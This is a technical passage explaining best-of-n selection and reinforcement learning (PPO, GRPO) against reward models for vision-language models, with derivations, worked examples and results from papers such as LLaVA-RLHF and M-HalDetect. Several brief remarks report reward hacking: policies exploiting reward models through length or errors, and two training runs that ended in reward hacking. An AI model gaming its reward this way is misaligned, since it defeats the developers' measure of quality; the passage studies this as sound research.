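Best-of-n sampling requires very little access to the policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) formalizes this access as the ability to draw answers from the policy and look up the reward of each. Developers can therefore use the technique with closed models, whose weights only the company that built them can change. For example, in *VILBENCH*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) used much smaller open VLMs as judges to select among answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. A developer can also replace the reward model at any time without changing the policy.

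### How far selection shifts the answers

Two formulas for the effect of best-of-*n* sampling follow from an argument about ranks. If no two answers to a prompt get the same score, each answer can be ranked by $u$, the share of the base policy's answers that score lower. For a random answer from the base policy, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of *n* answers has a $u$ below $t$ only if all *n* of them do, which happens with probability $t^n$. The density of the best answer's $u$ is therefore $n t^{n-1}$, which becomes more concentrated near 1 as *n* grows.

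The win rate is the probability that the selected answer outscores a fresh answer from the base policy. An answer at rank $u$ does so with probability $u$, so the win rate is the average of $u$:

$$\int_0^1 t \cdot n t^{n-1} \, dt = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

We can see this more quickly by drawing $n + 1$ answers and setting one aside as the competitor. Each answer is equally likely to be the best, so the competitor wins one time in $n + 1$.

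The density also gives the KL divergence. Selection makes an answer at rank $t$ exactly $n t^{n-1}$ times as likely as it was under the base policy, and the divergence averages the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers:

$$\int_0^1 n t^{n-1} \ln\left(n t^{n-1}\right) dt = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression is an upper bound for language models. Researchers had long treated it as exact. Similarly, $n/(n+1)$ is an upper bound on the win rate. The last column below shows the expected highest score among *n* answers, in standard deviations above the policy's average, if scores follow a normal distribution.

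| *n* | Win rate over one base sample | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Expected highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |

Returns diminish quickly. The first three extra samples raise the expected score by about one standard deviation, while going from 16 to 64 samples adds 0.57 standard deviations. But the divergence keeps rising by nearly the same amount each time *n* doubles.

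The factor $n t^{n-1}$ never exceeds *n*, so best-of-*n* sampling can make an answer at most *n* times as likely as it is under the base policy, a built-in limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have. If the base policy gives an answer once in a million tries, best-of-64 gives it at most 64 times in a million, however highly the reward model scores it.

Both formulas become loose when answers repeat, which happens often with short replies to visual questions. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that the procedure returns an answer $y$:

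$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the share that score strictly lower. Suppose the policy has only two replies to the motorcycle question, the right one with probability 0.05 and the wrong one with probability 0.95, and the reward model scores the right one higher. With 16 samples, the probability of the right reply is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 0.56. The divergence is 1.01 nats, well below the bound of 1.84, and the win rate is 75 percent instead of 94 percent, counting ties as half. As *n* grows, the divergence stays below $\ln 20$, about 3 nats, while the bound grows without limit.

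The formulas are nearly exact for long descriptions. Beirami and colleagues show that the error in the divergence is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. If no wording of a description has a probability above one in a million, the error at $n = 64$ is less than 0.01 nats. This still assumes that every answer gets a different score. A judge that grades from 1 to 5 produces many ties, and best-of-n chooses arbitrarily among tied answers.

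Beirami and colleagues also compare best-of-*n* with a procedure that keeps sampling until an answer's score passes a threshold. If a share $w$ of the base policy's answers pass, the procedure takes $1/w$ samples on average, its divergence from the base policy is $\ln(1/w)$, and its win rate is $1 - w/2$. With 16 samples on average, the win rate is 97 percent, slightly higher than for best-of-16, but the divergence is 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. With the threshold set so that the divergence matches best-of-16, the win rate is only 92 percent, though the procedure takes only about six samples on average. Best-of-*n* therefore has the higher win rate at the same divergence, but the lower one at the same average number of samples. It also needs no threshold, which would be hard to set because Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts.

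All these win rates are based on the reward model's own ranking, so human preference will improve by less. We can estimate how much less. If scores and true quality are both normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the expected quality of the selected answer is $\rho$ times the figure in the last column. A correlation of 0.5 means that the reward model ranks two random answers from the policy correctly two times in three. Best-of-16 then raises expected quality by 0.88 standard deviations and best-of-64 by 1.17. This estimate assumes that scores and quality stay related in the same way among the highest-scoring answers, and that assumption matters more as *n* grows.

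Theorists have disagreed about whether selecting the top answer is the best use of *n* samples. According to Sriraman and Block, an earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues assumed a reward model with a small squared error and judged the result by its expected true reward. Under those assumptions, best-of-*n* does worse than a regularized version can. Sriraman and Block object that multiplying all the scores by ten changes the squared error but not the selected answer, and that nobody observes a "true reward" when people only compare answers. They instead measure the reward model by how often it orders two base answers correctly, and the outcome by its win rate. By those measures, best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* is as good as any method that can only sample and score answers.

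Their assumptions fit human preferences better, since the evidence consists of comparisons. But the result holds only for a well-chosen *n*, because a large *n* can still lead to reward hacking. The right value depends on how well the base policy covers good answers and how accurate the reward model is, so in practice a developer has to find it by testing.

### Selecting descriptions with fewer hallucinations

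In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) used best-of-*n* to reduce errors in image descriptions by InstructBLIP, an open VLM from 2023. They had the model describe each of 4,000 COCO photographs four times at temperature 1.0. Ten annotators then marked each stretch of text in the 16,000 descriptions as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. Analysis meant interpretation that can't be checked against the image, such as a remark that a street scene shows the energy of city life. The resulting dataset is called M-HalDetect.

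The reward model is InstructBLIP with a classifier in place of its output layer. At the end of each sentence, it estimates the probability that the sentence is accurate, inaccurate or analysis. Gunjal and colleagues trained it on labelled sentences rather than preference pairs, and counted a sentence as inaccurate if any part of it was.

They first tried a two-class model, which treated analysis as accurate. It gave analysis very high scores, presumably because it is easier to recognize a vague interpretation as harmless than to verify a factual claim. Selection with that model would have favoured descriptions full of interpretation, so they used the three-class version.

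To score a description of *m* sentences, they averaged the negative logarithm of $p_j$, the probability that sentence *j* contains no hallucination:

$$s(y) = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln p_j$$

Lower scores are better. If three sentences have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.34. Replacing the sentence at 0.5 with one at 0.9 lowers the score to 0.14.

Like Yu and colleagues, Gunjal and colleagues didn't trust GPT-4 to detect hallucinations from a written account of the image, so they had people annotate descriptions of 50 new photographs. The truthful share in the table is the percentage of words, excluding the analysis, that belong to accurate statements.

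| Policy | Method | Reward model's score (lower is better) | Truthful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Greedy decoding | 0.97 | 71% |
| InstructBLIP | Best of 16 | 0.36 | 82% |
| InstructBLIP | Best of 64 | 0.26 | 87% |
| InstructBLIP | Worst of 64 | 1.76 | 53% |
| InstructBLIP after fine-grained DPO | Greedy decoding | 0.48 | 83% |
| InstructBLIP after fine-grained DPO | One sample at temperature 1 | 0.72 | 75% |
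| LLaVA | Greedy decoding | 0.38 | 81% |
| LLaVA | Best of 16 | 0.16 | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Greedy decoding | 1.26 | 48% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Best of 16 | 0.60 | 71% |

Best-of-64 cut the share of untruthful descriptions by more than half, from 29 to 13 percent. The first 16 samples accounted for 11 points of that reduction, and the next 48 added five. Worst-of-64, which returns the lowest-scoring answer, produced truthful descriptions only 53 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for best-of-64. The same policy therefore produces descriptions of very different quality, and the reward model can distinguish the best from the worst.

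Fine-grained DPO is a training method that uses the same annotations. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. M-HalDetect has no pairs, so Gunjal and colleagues adapted the method to single segments of a description. For a segment $s$, let

$$\rho_s = \ln \frac{\pi(s \mid x, \text{earlier text})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(s \mid x, \text{earlier text})}$$

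be the logarithm of how much more likely the segment has become. The loss is $-\ln \sigma(\beta \rho_s)$ for an accurate segment and $-\ln \sigma(-\beta \rho_s)$ for an inaccurate one, with $\beta = 0.5$. Lowering it makes accurate segments more likely than they were and inaccurate ones less likely. The version in the table ignores analysis. When Gunjal and colleagues trained the model to avoid analysis as well, the truthful share was 70 percent with greedy decoding, no better than before training. InstructBLIP often closes a description with a sentence of analysis, and they suspect that suppressing it led the model to keep writing after it had run out of accurate things to report.

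With greedy decoding, the trained model reached 83 percent while needing only one answer per request. This is about the same as best-of-16, since a one-point difference on 50 photographs means little. Best-of-64 was four points ahead. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to selection being able to draw on anything the policy can write, while training learns only from the descriptions in the dataset. The trained model also scored eight points lower when it sampled at temperature 1 than with greedy decoding. Best-of-*n* candidates have to be sampled, so selection may have to make up for a similar drop before it improves on the greedy answer. The theoretical win rate doesn't account for this drop because it compares the selected answer with another sample rather than with the greedy answer.

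The reward model was trained only on InstructBLIP's mistakes, but it also worked on two other VLMs. The gain was large for mPLUG-Owl, which started at 48 percent, and small for LLaVA, which started at 81 percent and whose training had focused on detailed descriptions. Training the reward model on a VLM's real errors probably helped, unlike the planted errors that Li, Fan and colleagues first used.

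Gunjal and colleagues noticed that some descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise. Their measure can't show how much detail was lost, because it includes nothing like AMBER's coverage score.

### Scoring whole answers or single steps

When a VLM writes out its reasoning, the reward model can score the finished answer (an outcome reward model) or each step (a process reward model). In work on text, process reward models have often guided mathematical reasoning better.

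Tu and colleagues compared outcome and process scoring for questions about images. GPT-4o wrote 16 worked solutions to each question in five benchmarks. Seven VLMs, most of them open models with three to eight billion parameters, graded every step from 1 to 5. Outcome scoring used only the last step's grade, while process scoring used the grades of all steps. Outcome scoring was ahead on four benchmarks, but by only 0.3 points on average. Process scoring was ahead by 1.7 points on RealWorldQA, which contains questions about everyday photographs. Tu and colleagues also tried intermediate versions on two benchmarks. Averaging the grades of the last two steps worked best there, half a point better than using the last grade alone.

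Whether selection helped depended much more on how heavily a question relied on the image. MathVerse contains versions of mathematics problems that put most of the information in the text and others that leave it in the diagram. On the text-heavy versions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.9 percent with greedy decoding to 62.2 percent with outcome scoring and 62.0 percent with process scoring. On the diagram-heavy versions, it fell from 51.0 percent with greedy decoding to 49.0 percent with outcome scoring and 48.9 percent with process scoring. On RealWorldQA, only four of the seven judges improved on GPT-4o's greedy answer, even with 16 candidates.

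An example from Tu and colleagues suggests why grading steps may not help with perception. The task is to find the perimeter of a parallelogram with sides of 10 and 12 metres. In one solution, o1 reads the diagram correctly and gets 44 metres. In another, it mistakes the 12 metres for the height, works out a side from the 60-degree angle, and gets 47.7. After the misreading, each step follows from the one before. URSA, a process reward model trained on more than a million examples, mostly in mathematics, scored the wrong solution 0.89 and the right one 0.72. The researchers think it had learned to give elaborate reasoning higher scores.

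They trained a process reward model, ViLPRM, from a 3-billion-parameter VLM on 73,560 scored steps that cover photographs and science questions as well as mathematics. ViLPRM scored the two solutions 0.76 and 0.82, so it picked the right one. To test the model, they built ViLBench, a set of 600 questions from the five benchmarks. They chose questions on which process scoring had done better than outcome scoring, so results on ViLBench can't show which kind is better in general.

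ViLBench is more informative about the effect of *n*. When Tu and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 8 to 16, average accuracy fell with all three general VLMs used as judges. The largest drop was from 29.0 to 26.7 percent, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With URSA and ViLPRM, accuracy rose by 0.3 points. A larger pool contains more good answers but also more wrong answers that look good, and a weak judge may pick those wrong answers more often. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may make fewer such mistakes.

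### Selection with newer models

When a question has a short answer that a program can compare, such as a number or a letter, majority voting is a strong alternative to a reward model. It returns the most common answer among the *n* samples and needs no training. Usman and colleagues compared it with selection based on the policy's internal signals, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma4-E2B on three reasoning benchmarks.

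Their score for an answer multiplies the model's confidence in its predictions by the share of its attention that went to the image rather than to text, each averaged over the answer's tokens. Each signal is weak on its own. The quarter of answers with the highest confidence was only 3.5 points more accurate than the quarter with the lowest, and for attention the gap was 4.8 points. Multiplying the two increased the gap to 6.0 points.

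They used the score both to pick the single best answer, as in best-of-*n*, and to weight votes. To set the weights, they ranked the *n* answers, gave the top one a weight of 1 and the bottom one 0, and spaced the rest evenly between. They then added up the weights of the answers that reached each final result. Suppose the three highest-ranked of eight answers give 12 and the other five give 15. A plain vote returns 15. The weighted vote returns 12, because the three answers giving 12 have a total weight of 2.57 and the five giving 15 have a total of 1.43.

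The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models and three benchmarks.

| Method | *n* = 8 | *n* = 16 | *n* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 50.8% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Highest score | 53.5% | 53.8% | 54.0% |
| Majority vote | 54.8% | 55.6% | 55.7% |
| Weighted vote | 55.6% | 56.4% | 57.1% |

Picking the highest-scoring answer gained less than three points with eight samples and only another half point with 32. Majority voting also levelled off by 16 samples. The weighted vote kept improving for longer because it uses both the scores and the agreement among answers. The comparison did not include a trained reward model, and a good one would probably narrow the gap between picking one answer and voting.

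Majority voting fails when the policy keeps making the same mistake. Li, Fan and colleagues tested this on hard questions about COCO photographs, for which their 8-billion-parameter policy's most common answer was wrong 32 percent of the time. Selecting answers with their trained scorers beat voting by 7 to 11 points on these questions. An untrained judge, which ranked answers by the probability a frozen VLM assigned to them, beat voting by 9 points. Voting led by 1.4 to 3.8 points on MathVista and MMMU, where the most common answer was usually right. They conclude that the gain from a scorer depends mainly on whether the policy's most common answer is reliable.

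The largest recent gains come from video. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* used two reward models to select among eight answers to questions from Video-Holmes, a test of reasoning about videos. Accuracy was 44.7 percent without selection, 54.8 percent with the generative reward model and 63.5 percent with the scalar one. Both did better than majority voting. Both models were built from Qwen3-VL-8B and trained on the same data, so this is one of the few direct comparisons between the two designs.

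The gain would be smaller over the whole test, though. The researchers left out every question for which all eight answers were right or all were wrong, because selection can't change the outcome there. If half the questions were of that kind, a gain of 19 points would shrink to about 9. The reward models had also been trained on this type of question, since some of their training pairs came from the training portion of Video-Holmes.

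Majority voting doesn't work for open-ended descriptions because two captions are almost never identical. These descriptions also show the largest gap between the best captions a policy can write and those a scorer can identify. Li, Fan and colleagues checked how well a perfect selector would do with the same 16 captions per photograph, and found that only 6 to 9 percent of its selections would mention an object that isn't in the image. The scorers trained on damaged captions therefore failed to pick good captions that were available.

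*Best-of-Evidence (2026)* attributes part of this difficulty to best-of-*n* selecting whole answers, while most checks on a VLM's output cover one claim at a time. A program can test a whole piece of code, but a detector confirms a single object and a closer look at the image settles a single detail. Each check takes compute, and many can't change the choice. If all 16 captions mention a red car, checking for the car doesn't help to choose between them. *Best-of-Evidence* therefore keeps the sampled answers fixed and checks claims that distinguish the leading candidates.

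## Reinforcement learning against a visual reward model

Reinforcement learning searches for good answers during training, so the trained policy generates only one answer per request, whereas best-of-*n* sampling repeats the search for every request.

### The policy that the objective favours

For one image and prompt, together written $x$, the objective with the divergence penalty is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

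where the sum runs over all possible answers. Since $r = \beta \ln e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms in the brackets combine into a single logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator looks like a probability distribution over answers, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, gives a proper distribution:

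$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the base policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

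In the motorcycle example, the base policy gives the right reply with probability 0.05. If the reward model scores the right reply 1.2 and the wrong one 0.4, the optimal policy gives the right reply 10 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$, 74 percent with $\beta = 0.2$, and 99.4 percent with $\beta = 0.1$. Best-of-*n* sampling would need about 99 samples per request to reach 99.4 percent.

A small $\beta$ also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. Suppose again that the base policy gives an answer once in a million tries, so best-of-64 gives it at most 64 times in a million. If the answer is bad but the reward model scores it 2 points above all the others, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ returns it 99.8 percent of the time, because the 2-point lead multiplies its odds by $e^{2/0.1} = e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

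Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Ordinary gradient descent can't train the policy on the score either, because choosing a token is a discrete step and the score can't be differentiated through it. Reinforcement learning algorithms instead sample answers and use their scores to determine which tokens to make more likely.

### One step of PPO

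Early work on reinforcement learning against a visual reward model usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO has to keep four models available during training, according to *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, 2025).

| Model | What it does | Weights during training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Updated |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come, given the tokens so far | Updated |
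| Reward model | Scores finished answers | Frozen |
| Base policy | Supplies the probabilities for the divergence penalty | Frozen |

One step goes as follows:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. Each token also carries a penalty of $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely it has become since the base policy.
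3. The value model's predictions turn these rewards into an advantage for each token, an estimate of how much better the answer turned out than expected.
4. The policy's weights change so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. The value model learns to predict the observed rewards more accurately.

The program then discards the answers and samples new ones from the updated policy.

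The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on an open VLM with about ten billion parameters, gives the formulas for the third and fourth steps. Let $s_t$ be the image, the prompt and the tokens before step $t$, and let $V(s_t)$ be the value model's prediction at that point. The advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

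Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on observed rewards rather than the value model's predictions. STEP3-VL-10B's developers set both to 1, as Sun and colleagues did in 2023. The intermediate predictions then cancel, and the advantage is the reward the answer earned from that token onwards minus $V(s_t)$.

In the motorcycle example, ignoring the penalty, a good value model predicts 0.44 before the first token, which is the average of the two replies' rewards, 1.2 and 0.4, weighted by how often the base policy gives each reply. Starting with "No" leads to the right reply and a reward of 1.2, so that token's advantage is 0.76. After "No", the value model should already predict about 1.2, so the remaining tokens get advantages near zero and "No" receives nearly all the credit. In the wrong reply, "The" gets an advantage of only −0.04, because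 the initial prediction of 0.44 was already close to that reply's reward of 0.4.

The update maximizes

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

averaged over all tokens, where $a_t$ is the token chosen at step $t$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, raising the probability of "No" from 0.05 to 0.06 improves the objective, but raising it further brings nothing more. For a token with a negative advantage, the incentive ends once its probability has fallen by 20 percent.

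Clipping matters because training usually makes several updates with one batch of answers. STEP3-VL-10B's developers split each batch into four parts, so by the fourth part the policy has moved away from the one that generated the answers, and the advantages have become less reliable. Clipping only discourages large changes within a step, so hundreds of small steps in one direction can still take the policy far from where it started. The divergence penalty is meant to limit this drift.

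### GRPO and the group average

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no value model. It draws a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and uses the group's average reward as the expected reward. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four answers get rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 1.12, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The policy learns to give the first two answers more often and the last two less often. Training usually keeps PPO's clipping and adds the divergence penalty to the loss.

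GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, as the formulas in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) show. In "No one is riding it", "it" would get as much credit as "No". If one false detail gives an otherwise accurate description a low score, GRPO penalizes the accurate sentences too. These errors should partly average out over many groups, since accurate sentences also occur in answers that score well.

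Subtracting the mean removes any constant that the reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt. Bradley–Terry training leaves this constant undetermined, so GRPO suits scalar reward models well. Dividing by the standard deviation is more debatable. Rewards of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 0 and −1, even though differences of 0.01 may be noise. Gulhane and Indurthi leave out the division because it weights prompts differently depending on how much their rewards vary.

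The division does help when a reward model makes large errors. If one answer scores 10 and three others score 0, the first gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had scored 0.1. But because the rescaling differs from prompt to prompt, a single $\beta$ no longer represents the same penalty for every prompt, and $\pi^*$ only roughly describes the policy that GRPO produces.

According to *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), PPO's updates vary less, while GRPO takes less memory and computation but is more sensitive to noisy rewards. The difference in results may be small. In *Generative RLHF-V*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) used both algorithms with scalar reward models to train four Qwen models of two to seven billion parameters. Across seven benchmarks, each algorithm did better in about half of the 28 comparisons.

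### LLaVA-RLHF and the need for captions

Sun and colleagues built LLaVA-RLHF in 2023, the first VLM trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. Its base policy was the version of LLaVA with better fine-tuning data, which had described a man riding the parked motorcycle. For each of 10,000 conversations about images, they sampled new final answers at temperature 0.7 and paid crowdworkers to compare them. The comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each.

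The reward model and the value model, which started as a copy of it, each had 13 billion parameters. LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them, made it possible to fit all four models on one GPU. Training used about 72,000 prompts: 50,000 questions from LLaVA's conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes-or-no questions. It ran for about 500 PPO steps of 512 answers each, with $\beta = 0.1$.

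In early experiments, the reward model was weak and sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. It had started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, so it presumably misinterpreted many of the same images. If both models detect a rider on an empty motorcycle, the reward model is unlikely to penalize an answer that mentions the rider. Developers of text models had dealt with weak reward models by repeatedly collecting new human comparisons, but Sun and colleagues thought this too expensive and doubted that more comparisons would correct the reward model's errors in interpreting images.

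Instead, they gave the reward model the facts in writing. For photographs from COCO, it received five human-written captions along with the image, the question and the answer. For the multiple-choice questions, it received three human explanations of the right choice. If all five captions describe a motorcycle and none mentions a rider, the reward model can use the text alone as evidence against an answer about the rider. They call the method Fact-RLHF. The reward model received the captions both when it was trained on comparisons and when it scored the policy's answers. The policy never received them, so the finished model works on images without captions. However, training requires images that people have already described, and captions omit many small details, so they offer little help in judging a claim about, say, the text on a distant sign.

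Two further terms adjusted the reward. The first added 2 points for a correct reply to a question with a known answer. The second depended on length, because policies trained on the reward model tended to write longer answers, which contained more hallucinations. It was a coefficient times the answer's length as a fraction of the 896-token maximum. The coefficient was −10 for general questions and −40 for detailed descriptions, so a 200-token description lost 8.9 points. For complex reasoning questions, it was +2.5, so longer answers earned slightly more.

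| Policy | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 86.3 | 1.76 | 67% | 52.1 |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | 94.1 | 2.05 | 68% | 51.4 |
| 13B, after supervised fine-tuning | 85.2 | 2.43 | 55% | 57.5 |
| 13B, after reinforcement learning | 95.6 | 2.53 | 57% | 60.1 |

GPT-4 judged the answers on LLaVA-Bench to be much more helpful after reinforcement learning. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general visual ability, the smaller model's score fell slightly and the larger model's rose. The results on hallucination are weaker than Sun and colleagues suggest. The MMHal-Bench score rose for both models, but it also rewards informative answers, and the share of answers with a hallucination increased slightly, by one or two of the 96 questions. For the 13-billion-parameter model, better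 demonstrations had already raised the MMHal-Bench score from 1.11 to 2.43, far more than reinforcement learning added.

The gains on LLaVA-Bench were also uneven. The smaller model's score rose by 14.5 points on complex reasoning, compared with 4.2 on conversation and 4.4 on detailed description. Training rewarded length only for complex reasoning, and GPT-4 may favor long answers, so part of that increase may be due to wordiness.

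Sun and colleagues also tried simpler versions of Fact-RLHF with the 7-billion-parameter policy. With a reward model of the same size and no captions, the LLaVA-Bench score rose only from 86.3 to 87.8. A 13-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 93.4 but left the MMHal-Bench score at 1.8, the same as before reinforcement learning. Fact-RLHF reached 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.1 on MMHal-Bench. The larger reward model therefore accounts for most of the gain in helpfulness, as measured by LLaVA-Bench. The added facts account for the gain on MMHal-Bench, though Fact-RLHF also gives extra points for correct replies, which may have contributed.

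After training, the model replied that the image shows the motorcycle parked at the roadside and does not indicate the rider's gender. This is better than inventing a man, but the model then discussed what gender "the rider" might have.

### Scoring a whole group in one pass

GRPO needs scores for several answers to the same prompt, and an ordinary scalar reward model processes the image again for each one. Yang and colleagues designed their reward model to avoid this. It reads the image, the prompt and all *n* answers as one sequence, with a special token between answers. A small network then turns the hidden state at the end of each answer into a score. Training maximizes the probability of the best answer under

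$$p(\text{answer } i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model when there are two answers. If four answers score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first has a probability of 64 percent.

The reward model can use earlier answers when it scores a later one, so it can detect, for example, that two answers disagree about the number of chairs. But the first answer can't be compared with an earlier one. Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training to keep the model from developing a bias toward particular positions.

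On a single H100 GPU, scoring four answers together was 3.9 times as fast as scoring them separately for videos, and about 2.0 times as fast for images. The speed-up is larger for videos because Molmo2-4B, the open VLM underlying the reward model, turns a video into far more tokens than an image, and joint scoring processes the visual input only once. In a test with 30 videos, the time per prompt for joint scoring stayed nearly constant as the number of answers rose from 2 to 16, while the time for separate scoring grew in proportion to the number of answers.

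They then used the reward model to train Molmo2-4B itself with GRPO. The policy generated four answers to each of 50,000 open-ended prompts about images and video. Training ran for 500 steps with $\beta = 0.05$ and the image encoder frozen.

| Policy | WildVision, win rate | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| After GRPO, answers scored together | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |
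| After GRPO, answers scored separately | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |

Performance held steady on 24 standard benchmarks with multiple-choice or short answers and rose by 1.8 points on EgoSchema, a test about first-person videos. So training on open-ended preferences doesn't necessarily damage a model's ability to answer questions with known answers.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two rows to the reward model's ability to compare answers directly. GRPO already compares answers after they are scored, by subtracting the group's mean, so any benefit must come from more accurate scores. Their tests of the reward models are consistent with this explanation. When both designs learned from the same 73,000 examples, joint scoring had much higher average accuracy on six benchmarks than separate scoring with Molmo2-4B (64.8 versus 54.0 percent), and slightly higher accuracy with Qwen3-VL-4B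 (65.1 versus 63.0 percent).

The policies also trained under different settings. The run with joint scoring updated all the policy's language weights, while the best run with separate scoring used LoRA, half the learning rate and a $\beta$ of 0.02. Yang and colleagues tried three other configurations with separate scoring, two of which ended in reward hacking, but none used the same settings as the joint-scoring run. The joint reward model had also trained on 7,198 votes from the WildVision site, which supplied the prompts for the benchmark with the largest gain. Joint scoring is clearly faster for video, but the experiment doesn't show how much better it makes the policy.

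### Comparing answers in pairs

Zhou and colleagues also score each answer against the rest of its group, but with a generative judge. The judge takes two answers, writes out its reasons, and scores each one. They also train the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred and −1 otherwise. This training requires only preference labels, since the judge generates the reasons itself.

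During GRPO, the judge compares every pair of answers in a group in both orders, and an answer's reward is the average of all the scores it receives:

$$S(y_i) = \frac{1}{2(n-1)} \sum_{j \neq i} \Big[ s(y_i \mid y_i, y_j) + s(y_i \mid y_j, y_i) \Big]$$

The two terms are the scores $y_i$ gets when it is shown first and when it is shown second, so any position bias tends to cancel.

One example shows four answers to a question about the flavour of a pink ice cream. An answer that guessed strawberry, reasoning from the colour, scored 7, 9 and 8 when it came first and 8, 8 and 9 when it came second, averaging 8.17. An answer that stated without reasoning that the flavour was strawberry averaged 5.00. A refusal and a remark about how good the ice creams looked each averaged 2.50 or less. For the usual group of five answers, this procedure requires 20 written judgments per prompt, whereas Yang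 and colleagues' design requires a single pass that generates no text.

Averaging made the scores more accurate. On a set of more than 5,000 answers that people had graded from 1 to 5, the correlation between the trained judge's scores and the human grades rose from 0.37 to 0.43. GPT-4o reached 0.48 with the same averaging.

The table shows results for one of the four policies, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. MIA-Bench tests how well a model follows detailed instructions, MM-SafetyBench tests how it handles harmful requests, and MM-Vet tests a mix of visual skills.

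| Training | MIA-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 97.1 | 50.7 | 68.3 |
| PPO, scalar reward model | 73.1 | 101.6 | 76.6 | 67.9 |
| GRPO, scalar reward model | 75.8 | 101.7 | 68.3 | 66.9 |
| GRPO, judge without extra training | 71.9 | 109.1 | 65.9 | 65.5 |
| GRPO, judge with supervised training | 76.2 | 103.5 | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| GRPO, judge trained by reinforcement learning | 79.9 | 113.7 | 74.9 | 72.9 |

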